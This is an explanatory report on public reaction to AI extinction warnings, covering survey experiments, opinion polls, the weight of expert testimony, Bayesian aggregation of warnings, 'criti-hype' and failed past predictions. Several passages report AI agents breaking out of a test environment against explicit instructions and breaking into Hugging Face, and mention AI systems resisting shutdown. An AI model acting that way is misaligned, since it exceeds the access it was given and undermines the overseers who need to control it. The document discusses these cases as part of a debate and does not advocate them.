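Some critics think extinction warnings do damage by drawing attention away from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this statement.

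The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. One group read five items about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms and another read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have, though not every experiment used all three measures.

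The existential items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. This study had a control group, so it is better evidence than the Observatory's that warnings change opinions, though the effect was modest.

The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same items did to people's ratings of *immediate* harms. If it is right, those ratings should fall.

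| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential items | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
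| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the items had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases. The only one that clearly passes the threshold is from February, when reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The drop in perceived impact in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Even after reading the existential items, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

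These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes individual readers stop caring about bias or unemployment. They don't rule out a small effect, and participants read five items only once, whereas the public has seen such warnings for years. A rating scale also lets people give both dangers the highest score.

Governments, research funders and newspapers have to choose which problems get their limited legislative time, money and front pages. A warning could leave every reader as worried about biased software as before and still lead a minister to postpone a law against it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords addressed this kind of distraction, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems. A review of research, *Anthropomorphism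 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experiments provide evidence against distraction in individuals but don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

To settle that question, researchers would have to compare research grants, bills and news coverage before and after a prominent warning, such as the extinction statement of May 2023. They might find that money for one danger replaced money for the other, or that alarm about extinction led to funding for regulators who then dealt with both. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

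### People who expect extinction but worry about other things

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously have concluded that it is a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand stricter regulation of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician.

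In an October 2025 study, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four short messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs and children scored highest, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

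Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more readily to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The test didn't examine any of these explanations, and it didn't measure whether anyone signed anything. Because the method only ranks messages against each other, it shows that the extinction messages moved people less than messages about jobs did, but not whether they moved people at all. Three sentences are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a single sentence can affect the result for a whole theme. An unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the result for mental health.

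The American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found a similar gap between belief and priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two, so most of the people who made AI a priority had other reasons.

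"Don't care" overstates the finding, since a voter may care a great deal about a third or fourth issue. But it is odd to think that AI will probably kill everyone and still rank two other issues above it. Some respondents may have meant extinction in the distant future, or may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. Others may never have thought about the question before. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

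### How wording changes the polls

Polls from the summer and autumn of 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans fear extinction. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, the week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the detailed results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a joint poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos on 21 October. The table compares them with the June poll.

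| Source | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Human extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| ABC News | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High | 33% |
| Blaze Media | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain or significant | 37% |
| Blaze Media | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

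A person could consistently belong to the 73% and not to the 27%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, for example, should probably call it unlikely but has every reason to be concerned. Agreeing with the phrase "could potentially threaten" also commits a respondent to very little, because AI could threaten humanity's survival without ending it. The two figures from *Politico*'s poll come from the same answers and differ only in whether they include "moderate". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described the larger figure as fear, although two-fifths of that group had chosen "moderate".

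People find AI much less frightening when they compare it with other dangers. In the October poll, extinction came last among the AI risks the article lists, well behind hacking, which 73% rated a high risk, and the loss of many jobs, at 65%. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could select up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of causes, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI among their three.

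Naming a cause can also create concern, because it gives people something to picture. In April 2023, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and 46% about AI doing so. This is illogical, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also worry that humanity will end. YouGov identified this as the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it.

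Some poll questions don't mention extinction. Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) found that 50% of Canadians regard AI as "a threat" to humanity, up four points in two years, but a respondent could have been thinking of unemployment.

### Changes since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", so its results can be compared over time. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was the same in a survey of 20,810 adults and in a smaller one that asked about AI only after general questions about extinction, so the order of the questions made little difference in this case. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025).

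These figures start a few weeks before Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed the extinction statement. Two years later, slightly fewer Americans were worried than before the statement. It may have prevented a larger fall, but it evidently did not start a lasting rise in public concern.

Concern later rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026 it went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Other recent polls also show more worry on the left, but the size of the gap varies. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. *Blaze Media* stressed how closely left and right agreed in *Politico*'s poll, but the figures it reported add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right who saw at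 least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey, found that views did not closely follow partisanship.

A poll taken only months earlier had found the opposite pattern. In early March 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and very conservative voters were the most concerned, at 63%, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Fox asked about disempowerment rather than extinction, and conservatives may simply find disempowerment more believable. Politics may also explain the difference, because President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *ABC News*, which could have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. None of these polls can separate the effect of his remarks from that of the summer's break-ins by AI agents or of the warnings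 themselves.

### Sharing the fear but not trusting the speakers

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about humanity's survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore hold both views, sharing a fear that several of those leaders have expressed while distrusting them.

These views are consistent, because the executives control the technology they warn about, and someone who thinks they are greedy or careless has more reason to fear what they build. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. The distrust also shows in the policies people favour. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

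People can also come to believe in a danger without taking anyone's word for it. The research firm Engagious tested scripts about the risks of AI on groups of liberals and conservatives, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In late July 2026, it tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

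For the August sessions, the firm dropped the three men from its script and described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It now admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Because of these other changes, and because the firm's summary gives no scores, the size of the incident's effect is uncertain.

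## How much a prominent person's warning counts as evidence

When Engagious told its July listeners that Musk, Altman and Amodei feared a catastrophe, it asked them to accept the danger on those men's word. People rely on this kind of evidence, which philosophers call *testimony*, for most of what they know about medicine, history and distant countries, so it isn't foolish to rely on it for AI. A warning of extinction counts for more if the speaker knows enough to judge the danger, has nothing to gain from exaggerating it, and didn't just get the idea from someone else who is giving warnings. If the speaker offers reasons that others can check, listeners can examine those instead, and the speaker's identity matters much less.

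### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the competence to do so. In his account, experts have enough relevant evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. Those who realise that they lack either one in another field have reason to be less confident in their claims there, even though a claim may turn out to be true by luck.

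Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, and that skills learned in one field work in the other. He thinks all three usually fail. Psychologists have found that skills carry over well between similar tasks but poorly between different ones, and that people sometimes apply a familiar skill where it makes no sense. In one study, experimenters included a trick question among ordinary mathematical problems, asking how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters of the schoolchildren answered with a number.

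Hawking was trespassing on another field when he warned about AI. His work in physics gave him no evidence about computer systems and no record of good judgement about them. However, his co-authors on the May 2014 article included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Ballantyne suggests that people who must leave their own field should never do so alone. Hawking also tended to speak conditionally, about what would follow *if* people built a full artificial intelligence. Ballantyne lets experts make such statements when another field has to establish the condition, but the claim about what follows should come from the expert's own field. Physicists don't study what self-improving machines would do to people. Hawking's warning therefore adds little, as testimony, to the warnings of the computer scientists he worked with.

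Musk is harder to classify. He isn't an AI researcher, but he helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started his own AI company, xAI, so he sees evidence that the public doesn't. Access to evidence is only one of Ballantyne's two requirements, however. Musk also competes with the companies he warns about.

Hinton is an expert on neural networks, and his view that they could surpass human intelligence deserves considerable weight. He thinks an AI might then kill everyone with engineered viruses or other weapons, but these are mostly outside his field. Consciousness is too, and very few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious, according to Prospect. Even a Nobel Prize winner, evidently, can take positions that most specialists reject. He was more modest about the chance of extinction, which he said nobody knows how to estimate.

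Coxon's warning is good evidence of what his colleagues believe. He had done pretraining research for three years and had worked on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models, according to Gizmodo. People who still worked at Anthropic confirmed his account. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* reports that one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But the warning is much weaker evidence that they are right, because people who do pretraining research learn how capable a model may become and little about whether such a model would escape control or could kill everyone.

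The same standard applies to people who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, who has rejected the fear of extinction for years, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so the award is no reason to believe Hinton over him. LeCun is speaking about his own field when he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He goes outside it if he predicts that companies and governments would correct a dangerous design in time, as Hinton does when he talks about viruses. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of doom unhelpful. He knows what his chips can do and what his customers plan to build, but that gives him no more authority on extinction than Musk has.

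### A question that belongs to no field

No profession studies extinction by AI the way cardiologists study heart attacks. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and they have rocks and fossils to examine. To judge whether AI could kill everyone, researchers would need to know how capable the systems will become, whether anyone can control them, how epidemics spread, how well power grids withstand attack and how armies guard their weapons. No one has all this expertise, so anyone who confidently answers yes or no is judging matters outside their own field.

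Ballantyne suspects that people *have* to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and he advises them to do it with colleagues from those fields, who can test the answer. The economist Noah Smith is therefore too harsh when he reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields. But Smith asks a fair question in the subtitle of his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*: who gets to define the boundaries of expertise? Both computer scientists and epidemiologists, for example, could claim expertise on the risk that AI causes extinction with a virus.

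Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient towards people who make judgements outside their own fields. They argue that such people have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but they also expect them to know whose opinions to take seriously. This suggests comparing speakers who are all partly outside their fields by whether they have consulted the relevant experts. A computer scientist who has asked virologists whether an engineered disease could reach every isolated community deserves more trust than one who assumes that a clever enough machine would find a way. Similarly, a linguist who says that chatbots don't understand language has not shown that they are harmless, and ought to ask people who study computer security what harm they could do.

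### How warnings add up

Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a listener starts with a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 2% that AI will cause human extinction this century. The odds are then 2 to 98. She hears a warning, and she estimates that 60 out of 100 people in the speaker's position would give it if the claim were true and 40 out of 100 would give it even if the claim were false. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by it:

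2/98 × 1.5 = 3/98

Odds of 3 to 98 correspond to a credence of 3/101, or about 3%. One warning of this strength should hardly change her mind.

Ten such warnings can have a large effect, but only if they are independent. If they are, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 57.7 in total. The odds become roughly 115 to 98, and her credence rises to about 54%. If nine of the speakers are repeating what the first one told them, they would have said the same thing whether or not the first speaker was right. Their warnings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her credence should stay near 3%. Real cases usually fall in between.

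| How many of the ten warnings are independent | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 54% |

The 2% and the 1.5 are invented, and other values would give different results. But whatever the values, ten famous names may provide ten times as much evidence as one name, or only as much as one.

Many of the best-known warnings share a source. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months about a decade ago among a small group of people who were convinced that AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone built in specific safeguards. Many of them worked in AI, and he describes Bostrom as their figurehead. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book when he compared AI to nuclear weapons. People more senior than Coxon had given much the same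 warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

The warnings of September 2026 also overlapped. Coxon was reporting the fears of colleagues such as Hubinger, so counting both men's statements partly counts Hubinger twice. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate reasonable but did not give his own. O'Connell attributes the 10% figure to Coxon, while most reports attribute it to Hubinger, so a reader who saw both versions could mistake one estimate for two.

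Paul Christiano's warning may be more independent. Chivers says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Someone who gives up a view he has held for years has probably responded to new evidence. However, Christiano has long belonged to the same circle of researchers, and he gave his warning while announcing that he was joining a safety team at OpenAI.

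The probability that speakers give matters too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks that people will probably survive. If ten people all arrived at 10% from the same evidence, a listener who trusts them completely should also estimate 10%. She should go higher only if each of them had evidence that the others lacked.

Denials add up in the same way. A denial that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true lowers a credence of 2% to about 1.3%. Ten sceptics who repeat one argument count as one sceptic, and many sceptics on the political left do share an argument. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, names Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal of these critics. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, calls AI elaborate autocomplete that strings words together without understanding them. Transformer's *The left is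 missing out on AI* complains that the left as a whole has talked itself into hating, mocking and ignoring the technology.

One employee's resignation with a warning is weak evidence. AI companies employ thousands of people, so even if the fear of extinction were groundless, a few of them would hold it and reporters would find them. The share of people in the same position who agree is more informative, which is why surveys that also ask researchers who never speak to the press are useful.

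### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics who accept a company's boasts about its product but call the product bad instead of good. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to Meta, which tells investors that its technology is extremely good at making people buy things, so a critic who accuses Meta of controlling minds is confirming its sales pitch.

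In the autumn of 2026, several commentators applied the idea to warnings from the AI companies' own staff. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the British author Richard Seymour argues that people who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He also thinks the danger gives the companies an excuse to keep building, because they can say that less conscientious people will build the technology if they don't. Serazio argues in *Fortune* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Zeteo, 2026), the technology critic Paris Marx makes a similar case about the press and potential investors,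 and considers the environmental damage from AI companies the greater threat.

The companies did have shares to sell. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that American companies file before offering shares to the public. OpenAI was also planning an offering. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". In Sweden, a Dagens PS columnist insisted in *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* that the timing was no coincidence.

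The other suspected motive is favourable regulation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects the companies of wanting laws that raise costs and so hold back their rivals. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* suggests instead that the companies want to avoid binding rules. It notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States. The sequence is suggestive but doesn't show that the first remark led to the second.

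The charge can be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Seymour's Jacobin essay accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that there are plenty of true believers but argues that their view became standard in the industry partly because it suited the companies.

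*The Contrarian*'s version weakens the warnings as evidence more than it may seem to. People who expect AI to fizzle out have little reason to apply to Anthropic, and a company that wants to seem both powerful and responsible has good reason to hire people who take the danger seriously. Its staff would then be frightened, and honest about it, whether or not the danger was real.

### What a sales pitch would predict

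If the warnings are a deliberate sales pitch, we should expect different evidence than if the speakers mean them, though many of the facts fit both explanations.

| Fact | If the warnings are a sales pitch | If the speakers mean them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff warn of extinction while their company keeps building | Expected | Expected if they think a more careless rival would build it anyway |
| Warnings multiplied in the months before planned share sales | Expected | No surprise, since AI agents broke into computers in the same months |
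| Company leaders ask for regulation | Expected if the rules would hurt rivals more | Expected |
| People gave the same warnings before the companies existed | Unexpected | Expected |
| Some speakers gave up their posts | Unexpected | Expected |
| The warnings led politicians to propose bans | Unexpected | Expected |

Hawking and Bostrom published their warnings in 2014, a year before OpenAI began and seven years before Anthropic did, and neither was selling an AI system. The companies therefore can't have invented the danger, but they may still have found it useful. According to Seymour, fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. Academics had a financial motive as well. In 2016, after Hawking spoke at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, an article in The Conversation argued that talk of an "existential threat" attracted generous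 funding and the company of the technology elite.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, although speaking out against AI companies can also bring rewards. The newsletter Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. But sincere people can be wrong, and some have given up good careers for beliefs that turned out to be false.

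It is harder to explain why companies would market themselves with warnings that threaten their income. According to Phillips, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. *Big Technology* points out that such pauses would slow the companies just when they needed growth to justify their valuations, and concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". The German newspaper taz, in *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, suspects a marketing strategy, but also mentions that OpenAI was postponing its share offering over safety concerns. If that is right, the concerns have delayed the sale of shares, which would count against the marketing explanation.

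*The Contrarian* suggests that even a slowdown might help some companies, by giving them more time to increase their profits before they sell shares. That is possible. But if critics treat calls for strict laws, voluntary rules and a slowdown all as marketing, nothing the companies say could count against the charge, so what they do say can't support it either.

A better test is to compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. Salespeople who exaggerate a danger should sound calmer among themselves. Coxon claimed the reverse in the post that Zeteo reproduced, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people express fear. We have only his word for this, but internal messages could confirm or refute it if a court or parliamentary inquiry obtained them. There is also a hint that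 some people doubted fear was good marketing. Willison (2026) quotes remarks from August 2026 in which Amodei mentioned that some people had urged Anthropic to run a glossy campaign with a positive message. He rejected the idea because he thought the public would find it deceptive.

The evidence therefore counts against deliberate deception, at least by Coxon and Hinton, but not against the weaker charges that sincere warnings help to sell AI or that companies attract people inclined to give such warnings.

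### Interests on the other side

Sceptics have interests too. Nvidia earns most of its money from the data centres that AI companies build, so Huang would lose a great deal if fear of extinction led governments to stop construction. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company that is developing a different kind of AI. It should find investors more easily if they think language models are a dead end. *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (McNamee, 2026), by an early investor in Google and Facebook, warns of a financial bubble instead. McNamee's field is finance, so his view of the bubble deserves more weight than his view of extinction risk. Campaigners against superintelligence need money as well, and according to *The Contrarian*, think tanks in their movement have received many millions from Silicon Valley.

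Executives with a financial interest in AI may stress the danger to make investors see their product as powerful, or play it down to reassure customers and regulators. So knowing that Huang and Amodei both profit from AI doesn't help much in judging which of them is right when they disagree.

### What a motive can and can't show

Bayes' rule also shows how much a motive should matter. In the earlier example, the speaker's warning was 1.5 times as likely if the claim was true, which raises a credence of 2% to about 3%. But half of the people in that position might give the warning whatever they knew, because it benefits them, while the rest behave as before. Out of 100 people, 80 would then warn if the claim were true and 70 if it were false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and the warning raises the 2% credence to only about 2.3%. If everyone in that position would give the warning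 regardless, the ratio is 1 and the listener's credence should stay at 2%.

She shouldn't drop below 2%, though, unless such people are *more* likely to warn when there is no danger. Serazio's argument suggests they might be, since he says the industry's sales pitch has become more frenzied as its finances have become more precarious. If companies with weak technology warned the loudest, a loud warning would be a sign of weak technology. The extinction statement of 2023 doesn't fit that pattern, because the heads of three of the leading companies signed it. Three signatures can't settle the matter, but the critics would need some evidence about who warns before they could treat a warning as reassuring.

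All of this concerns how far to trust a speaker's word. Listeners can judge an argument without that trust, by following its steps and checking its facts themselves. According to Ballantyne, vitamin C manufacturers paid for Pauling's campaign, which was a good reason to distrust him. But to find out whether he was wrong, researchers had to give people the vitamin and see whether they got better. If it had worked, he would have been right regardless of who paid for the campaign.

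Jones complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would. This is largely fair as a comment on the thread, since readers with nothing else to go on could only decide whether to trust Coxon. But the claim that it is "all hype" is no easier to check, and Phillips argues that suspecting criti-hype is no substitute for examining the evidence. He recalls the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms did not mean that there were no wolves. In support, he cites warnings from people with no AI product to sell, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey was warning about the systems that banks depend on, so his warning is independent testimony for a serious danger, not for extinction.

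People can assess the dispute over the attack on Hugging Face without deciding whom to trust. Phillips stresses that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment despite explicit instructions not to go online. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, Seymour replies that OpenAI had connected the agents to tools and relaxed their safety restrictions to test their abilities, so they were only doing what the company had set them up to do. Both descriptions could be accurate, since agents can ignore one restriction after a company has relaxed others. Investigators can check by comparing the agents' instructions with the records of what they did, and the findings would be the same regardless of who asked for them or what financial interest that person had.

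## What past failed predictions show

Nobody can check in advance whether AI will kill everyone, so sceptics often turn to the record of earlier predictions, which looks poor. Mind Matters gives two examples. Around the first Earth Day, in April 1970, environmental campaigners warned that civilisation would end within decades, and it did not. In 1956 the founders of AI research hoped to make great progress in a single summer, but they failed. Sceptics infer from this record that warnings about AI will probably prove wrong too.

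How much a failed prediction should count against later warnings depends on why it failed. Ehrlich, a biologist who forecast mass starvation, had a wrong model of the world. Other predicted disasters may have been avoided because people acted on the warnings or were lucky. A wrong model is a good reason to distrust later forecasters who reason the same way, but a disaster avoided by luck is not.

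### Earth Day and the summer of 1956

George Wald, a Harvard biochemist and Nobel laureate, made the prediction about civilisation. Harvard Gazette's *The culture of Earth Day* (2020) places it in a speech at the University of Rhode Island later that year. *Earth Day 2008 predictions of environmental disaster were wrong* (2008), a list of failed forecasts from the advocacy group Washington Policy Center, dates it to 19 April, three days before Earth Day. In both sources, Wald predicted that civilisation would end within 15 to 30 years *unless* people took immediate action.

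In 1970 the United States tightened its Clean Air Act and set up the Environmental Protection Agency. Mind Matters says that "the usual muddle of public and private actions" was enough to reduce pollution substantially, and treats this as a reason to discount doomsday warnings. But Wald had asked for action, and people at least partly took it, so civilisation's survival can't refute his warning. He was probably still wrong, since it is hard to see how pollution could have ended civilisation by 2000 even without new laws.

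Mind Matters adds that the Earth Day campaigners had an advantage because pollution had straightforward remedies, whereas nobody understands consciousness. The article's point is that conscious machines will be hard to build. But the comparison is less comforting for anyone who expects people to cope again, because nobody has a straightforward remedy for an AI system that its operators can't control.

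Paul Ehrlich of Stanford, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, made a prediction that more clearly came from a wrong model. According to a column in The Daily Signal, he predicted in 1970 that within ten years at least 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death. Famines did kill people in the 1970s, but far fewer than that. Ehrlich had projected population growth without allowing for how much more food farmers would grow with new varieties of wheat and rice.

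The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the iPod to show the mistake of assuming that a trend will continue, in his 2017 MIT Technology Review essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. The music storage on a $400 iPod rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, doubling almost every year. If it had then doubled every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because hardly anyone needed more. Anyone who forecasts AI performance by extending a rising curve needs a reason to think the curve will continue.

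Luck may also explain why some predictions failed. Wald spoke of "problems facing mankind", and in 1970 these included nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, within the shorter of his two deadlines, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. His superiors might not have retaliated even if he had reported an attack, but avoiding nuclear war may have depended on his guess.

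The AI pioneers made a different kind of mistake, because they predicted success rather than disaster. Mind Matters says they predicted that machines would use language, form abstract concepts and improve themselves "over a single summer". In their proposal for the Dartmouth College workshop, they named these as goals but promised only a significant advance on one or more of them. Even that was too hopeful, because they badly underestimated the difficulty. Their failed prediction of success is mainly a reason to distrust timetables for AI, including Coxon's fear that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. It doesn't show that the goals were impossible, since machines do now use language, about seventy years after the workshop.

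### The Y2K problem

People still disagree about why the "millennium bug" (Y2K) did so little harm. For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have read the year as 1900. Some people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and only minor faults occurred.

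Many engineers regard the Y2K bug as a disaster that they prevented. Sceptics point out that some countries and many small businesses did little to prepare yet had few problems. The engineers can answer that those places depended less on computers, or used software that its makers had already fixed for everyone. Both sides may be partly right, since some repairs may have prevented serious failures while others wasted money.

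The lack of major computer failures on 1 January 2000 doesn't show whether the Y2K warnings were justified, because believers and skeptics alike expected few problems once the repairs were done. Tests before that date gave better evidence. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, so they knew the fault was real, although they didn't know how far the damage would spread. Developers can likewise test whether an AI system disobeys instructions or resists being shut down, but they can't test whether this would lead to extinction, as the warnings predict.

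### Coffee and other single examples

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander criticized arguments from failed predictions in an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He had read a thread claiming that people once feared coffee, that coffee turned out to be safe, and that fears about AI would therefore prove groundless too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and objected that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. He also thought the example was poor, because kings had feared that people would plan revolutions in coffee houses, and people did.

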